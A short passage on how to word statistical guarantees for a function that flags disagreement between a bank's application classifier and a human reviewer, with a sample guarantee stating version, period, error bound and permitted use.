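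Each guarantee should state the classifier version it covers, the period the applications came from, the reviewer, and how the bank may use the function. For example, a guarantee could read, "With failure probability 0.01, this function disagrees with the reviewer on at most 10 percent of decisions by version 3.1, for applications like those received from January to March. It is for sorting decisions for review, not for filtering or training."
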